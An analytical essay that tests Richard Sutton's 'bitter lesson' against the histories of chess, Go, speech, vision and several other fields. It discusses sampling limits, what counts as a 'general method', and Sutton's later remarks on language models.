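The ImageNet estimates compare neural networks only with each other, so they don't show whether SIFT lost because of computation. For vision, this is the evidence Sutton needs most. To get it, somebody would have to give the best systems of 2011 as much computation as AlexNet used and let their builders adapt them to it.

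Sutton contrasts computation with human knowledge of a problem, while these studies contrast it with everything else, so we could not tell from even exact shares whether he or his critics are right. The studies' "software" includes both Stockfish's rules for king safety, which he would call human knowledge, and the shortcuts in residual networks, which he would call part of a general method. Hernandez and Brown attribute most of their 44-fold gain to general techniques. A large share for software in vision is therefore compatible with his argument, but much of the chess software before 2020 was the kind he advises against.

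## Whether the four cases support a general rule

Sutton calls his conclusion "the biggest lesson that can be read from 70 years of AI research". Four histories are too few to support a rule that broad, especially since he picked fields where methods that rely on computation had already outperformed the alternatives. The rule's main terms are also vague enough to fit almost any outcome. The histories do support a weaker claim, that the best systems contain less hand-written knowledge as computers get faster.

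### The argument in steps

Sutton doesn't set out his reasoning formally, but it needs at least these premises:

1. In each field, researchers built in human knowledge, and at first it helped.
2. In each field, that knowledge later stopped helping and got in the way.
3. In each field, the breakthrough came from an opposing approach that scaled up search and learning.
4. The four fields are typical of AI research as a whole.
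5. What was true of the past 70 years will stay true.

The histories confirm that human knowledge helped at first. They give much less support to the claim that it later got in the way. The best evidence for that claim is a few episodes, such as the rigid symmetry filters in Go networks. An opposing approach clearly won in vision, but Deep Blue and the first AlphaGo combined human knowledge with heavy computation. Even if the histories were perfectly accurate, Sutton would need evidence that the four fields are typical, and he gives none.

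Sutton expects the pattern to last because the cost of computation keeps falling. Suppose a program full of human knowledge starts 400 rating points ahead of a more general program, but gains 60 points with each doubling of computing power while the general program gains 100. The lead shrinks by 40 points per doubling and disappears after ten doublings, or 20 years if computing power doubles every two years.

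This argument does not depend on a sample of fields, but it assumes that built-in knowledge makes a program gain less from extra computation. If somebody can add the knowledge to the general program without reducing those gains, the combination stays ahead permanently. Only the histories can show which usually happens, and their evidence is mixed. The phonetic distinctions in SPHINX, for example, became more useful as the training data grew.

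### Four fields that computation had already won

By March 2019, scaled-up learning had produced the best-known success in each of Sutton's four fields. He describes these cases as some of "the most prominent" and doesn't claim to have chosen them at random. Because he lists only cases in which the rule held, we can't use them to estimate how often it holds.

Even a random sample of four would show little. If the rule fails in a share $f$ of all AI fields, the chance that four random fields include no failure is

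$$(1-f)^4 .$$

If the rule fails in a fraction $f$ of fields, the chance that it holds in four independent fields is $(1-f)^4$. This chance stays above 5% until $f$ reaches about 0.53, so four successes are compatible with a rule that fails half the time. The four fields are also not independent. DeepMind used nearly the same program for chess and Go, and Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto helped bring deep networks to both speech and vision around 2012. If the four fields count as two independent cases, the limit on $f$ rises to 0.78.

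The four fields also share features that make learning easier. A 2025 essay, *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, points out that all four have goals that are easy to measure and problems that are easy to represent as data. A chess game has a winner, and a recording has a correct transcript. Most organisations find it hard to define good work. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, whom Nielsen quotes, suggests that the lesson applies more where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. It would then apply more to chess, where masters can't write down everything that makes a position look good, than to modelling how a wave travels through rock, which physicists can describe with equations.

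A fair sample would start from a list of problems AI researchers were working on at some early date, such as the session titles of a 1980 conference. It would include problems that nobody solved and problems for which hand-designed methods are still best. Somebody would then record, at five-year intervals, what kind of system performed best on each problem. Nobody seems to have done this.

### Three fields from another study

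The next best evidence is a list of fields compiled for a different purpose. Besides chess and Go, Thompson and colleagues studied weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, which they chose for their economic importance. They were measuring the effect of computing power, so their list probably favours fields where it matters, which should help Sutton's case.

For about half a century, the best weather forecasts came from programs that solve the physical equations for air, heat and moisture on a grid covering the globe. Faster computers allowed finer grids, and forecasts kept improving. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a neural network trained on about 40 years of past weather, beat the leading European physics model on about 90% of the measures its builders tested. The learned model won, as Sutton would expect, but the physics models had not plateaued. GraphCast's training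 data also depended on a physics model, which meteorologists had used to fill the gaps in the weather records.

Protein folding fits Sutton's account better. The task is to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Researchers long relied on physical simulation and hand-designed formulas that scored how plausible a shape was. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a neural network that learned from known structures, won the field's regular blind contest by a wide margin in 2020. Its designers had built in the rule that rotating a molecule does not change its shape. For AlphaFold 3 (2024), they removed this rule from the part of the network that produces the shape and trained that part on randomly rotated examples instead.

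Rezende credits progress on protein folding to combining human knowledge with learning, which is a good description of how AlphaFold 2 works. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) predicts that people will need less and less knowledge of proteins to build such systems, but that the systems will still benefit from working only on proteins.

Oil exploration does not fit Sutton's account so far. Companies send vibrations into the ground, record the echoes and compute a picture of the rock. In the early 1980s, geophysicists proposed a method that runs the equations for the waves backwards in time. Companies adopted it widely only in the 2000s, when their computers were fast enough. Neural networks now help with steps such as finding geological faults in the picture, but producing the picture still depends mainly on the physics.

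More computing power helped in all three fields, which supports half of Sutton's argument. But in weather forecasting and oil exploration, most of that power went into applying human knowledge more exactly. The physicist Kyle Cranmer, whom Nielsen also quotes, gives a stronger example from lattice field theory, a way of calculating how subatomic particles behave. Some problems in that field are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become solvable when people build in the symmetries, and Sutton advises against building in this kind of knowledge.

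### Integer factorisation

Nielsen thinks that for every success like AlphaZero there is a problem on which human understanding has done far more than Moore's law. His example is factoring a large whole number, which means finding smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it. For example, 91 is 7 times 13.

Standard estimates of the work involved support him. For a number $n$, a leading method of 1975 (the continued fraction method) and the best one since the 1990s (the number field sieve) take roughly

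$$e^{\sqrt{2\,\ln n\,\ln\ln n}} \quad\text{and}\quad e^{1.92\,(\ln n)^{1/3}(\ln\ln n)^{2/3}}$$

steps. For a number of 250 digits, a size that researchers managed to factor in 2020, the newer method needs about 20 trillion times fewer steps. Computing power that doubled every two years would have grown only about six-million-fold between 1975 and 2020. For a 50-digit number, the newer method's advantage is less than a thousandfold. (The formulas leave out smaller terms, so all these ratios are rough.) The better idea therefore matters most for large numbers, which nobody could attempt without fast computers.

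An obvious objection to the factoring example is that Sutton wrote about AI, and factoring is not an AI problem. Nielsen answers that this objection avoids the difficulty by counting as AI only the problems that hand-designed methods handle badly. But Sutton is entitled to limit his claim to AI, and Nielsen's other examples, operating systems and pocket calculators, are well outside that field.

But the boundary of AI moves. Route planning was once an AI problem, and researchers at SRI published a search method for it in 1968 while building a robot. Today's navigation programs use hand-designed shortcuts that exploit the structure of road networks, and few people call these programs AI. If problems stop counting as AI once people find a good exact method, the remaining problems will mostly be ones where human knowledge fell short. Sutton's rule would then be true partly by definition. Fixing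 the list of problems in advance would prevent this.

### What "ultimately" and "general method" cover

The claim that general methods "ultimately" win means that after some date they will lead for good. Past results cannot refute this, because that date may still be in the future, so even the 20-year lead of hybrid chess programs does not count against the rule. Past results also cannot prove it, because a general method that leads now may fall behind later.

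Sutton comes closest to giving a timescale when he mentions the length of a typical research project. If that means ten years, the rule fails in chess, speech and vision, where neural networks took more than 20 years to overtake older methods.

The term "general method" is just as flexible. Deep Blue's basic search procedure works for many two-player games, but its chips could play only chess. If "general" describes the search procedure, it also describes Deep Blue's rival programs. If it describes the whole machine, Deep Blue was one of the least general systems of its time.

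AlphaZero is general in another sense, because the same training method works for several games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this point about AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, in a September 2025 interview titled *Richard Sutton*. Sutton replied that the idea was "totally general" and that DeepMind had not tried to build one system for all the games.

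No learning method can be completely general. Suppose a program has seen a lamp go on, off, on and off, and must predict what comes next. If every continuation is equally likely, no program can do better than a coin toss. Predicting "on" makes sense only if we assume that the world tends to follow regular patterns. *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (2019) gives a mathematical argument that learning needs an assumption of this kind, called a bias, and that a bias towards some answers is a bias against others.

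Sutton seems to accept part of this. He told Patel that the standard training procedure does nothing to make a network generalise well, and that when one does, "The researchers did it." A method can therefore depend heavily on human choices and still be general in his sense.

Training examples made by people pose a further problem, because they can be counted as evidence for or against the rule. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, points out that Sutton writes about the knowledge of researchers, which leaves out the knowledge in training data. A chess program can generate as many games as it needs, but large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, learn from text that people have to write. These models strongly support Sutton's rule if that text counts as data, but they are the largest exception to it if the text counts as human knowledge.

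Rogers counts training text as human knowledge. In the full essay, which the machine-learning conference ICLR published, she likens choosing training texts for a particular test to the old practice of writing rules by hand. The comparison is fair for texts that developers pick for a purpose, but less convincing for most training text, since nobody decided what a model should learn from each page.

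### The rule as a claim about direction

Sutton's rule is easiest to defend as the claim that the leading systems in a field come to contain less hand-written knowledge over time. This is true of all four of his fields, and of weather forecasting and protein folding. The claim can hold even if hybrids lead for decades and human knowledge helps during that time.

Several later writers have reached a similar view. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* says that Sutton was right about the direction but that scaling alone is not enough. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) calls scale necessary but not sufficient, and attributes the popular belief that "Scale Is All You Need" to a misreading of the essay, by Sutton or his readers. Even Brooks granted in 2019 that Sutton had used "many good examples". These writers judge Sutton's conclusion more than his facts, and no historian seems to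 have published a detailed check of the four histories.

The weaker rule gives researchers much less guidance. A chess programmer who believed it in 2005 would still have been right to spend the next ten years improving a hand-written evaluation function.

It does have the advantage that experiments could refute it. One could take a hand-written part out of a system and measure how much worse the system gets, then repeat this with more and more computing power $C$. The benefit of the part is

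$$B(C) = \text{performance with the part} - \text{performance without it}.$$

Sutton's original third observation implies that $B$ eventually becomes negative, while the weaker rule implies only that it falls towards zero. The weaker rule would be false if, in most fields on a list fixed in advance, $B$ held steady or grew while computing power rose a thousandfold.

*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports an experiment of this kind, which replaced hand-tuned rules in a game-playing program with learned components. The learned components did about as well even in the games the rules were designed for, and seemed to do better on new tasks. The one clear exception was clipping, which still helped in several games. Clipping limits the size of the rewards a program learns from, so that games with huge scores do not destabilize training. Repeating the experiment with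 10 and 100 times the computation would show whether the benefit of clipping fades too.

The comparisons of vision transformers with convolutional networks come closer to a full test because they covered a wide range of training data. Convolution stopped helping but did not become a handicap, which fits the weaker rule and not the original one. The return of hand-designed inputs in Stockfish is evidence against the trend. A few such reversals would not refute a long-term trend, but 20 years of them in several fields would.

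### What Sutton has said since

In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton said he had written versions of the essay and given a talk on it at least a year before the final version. He said it was not a response to recent events and owed at least as much to his experience of symbolic AI, the attempt to build intelligence from hand-written facts and rules. That may explain why his histories read more like memories of a long dispute than studies of four fields.

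Sutton now puts less emphasis on the conflict between prior knowledge and learning. He told Sequoia Capital that there is "nothing wrong with prior knowledge" and that AlphaZero's success without human games "could have gone either way". He also said that researchers still need sophisticated algorithms, provided they scale with computation.

Sutton was less cautious with Patel. He said that researchers could start with human knowledge and scale up from there, but that "in practice, it has always turned out to be bad". His explanation, which he admitted was speculation, was that people get locked into the knowledge-based approach. "Always" is wrong, because Stockfish's first neural network, Google's deep speech recogniser and AlphaGo Master all began with help from human knowledge and still succeeded.

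Sutton also said wrongly in that interview that AlphaZero, unlike AlphaGo, used temporal-difference learning, a method he helped to invent, in which a program adjusts each prediction towards a later one. AlphaZero's builders instead trained its value estimates on the final results of games.

His remarks on language models matter more for the rule, because they concern a case that is still undecided. He told Patel that these models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be "another instance of the bitter lesson". In 2026 he called language models both a positive and a negative example, because they made enormous scaling possible, but he thinks the limited supply of human text will eventually hold them back. The Tech (2026), reporting on his MIT lecture, says he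 considers them a "dead end" for superintelligence.

Sutton has a stake in this prediction. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton has founded a company to build AI that learns in real time. The prediction is still a better test of his rule than the four histories because he made it before the outcome was known. He also calls the training text human knowledge, so he cannot count the success of language models as a simple win for computation.

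He has set no deadline, however, and so far the prediction has not come true. Developers still train the leading models of late 2026 on human text first, and then by reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. This is closer to the way DeepMind trained AlphaGo than to the way it trained AlphaZero.

Patel also asked whether the lesson would still apply once AI systems can do AI research themselves. Sutton answered that it was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and need not hold for the next 70 years. His advice to researchers depends on the premise that the pattern will last, and he abandons that premise here.
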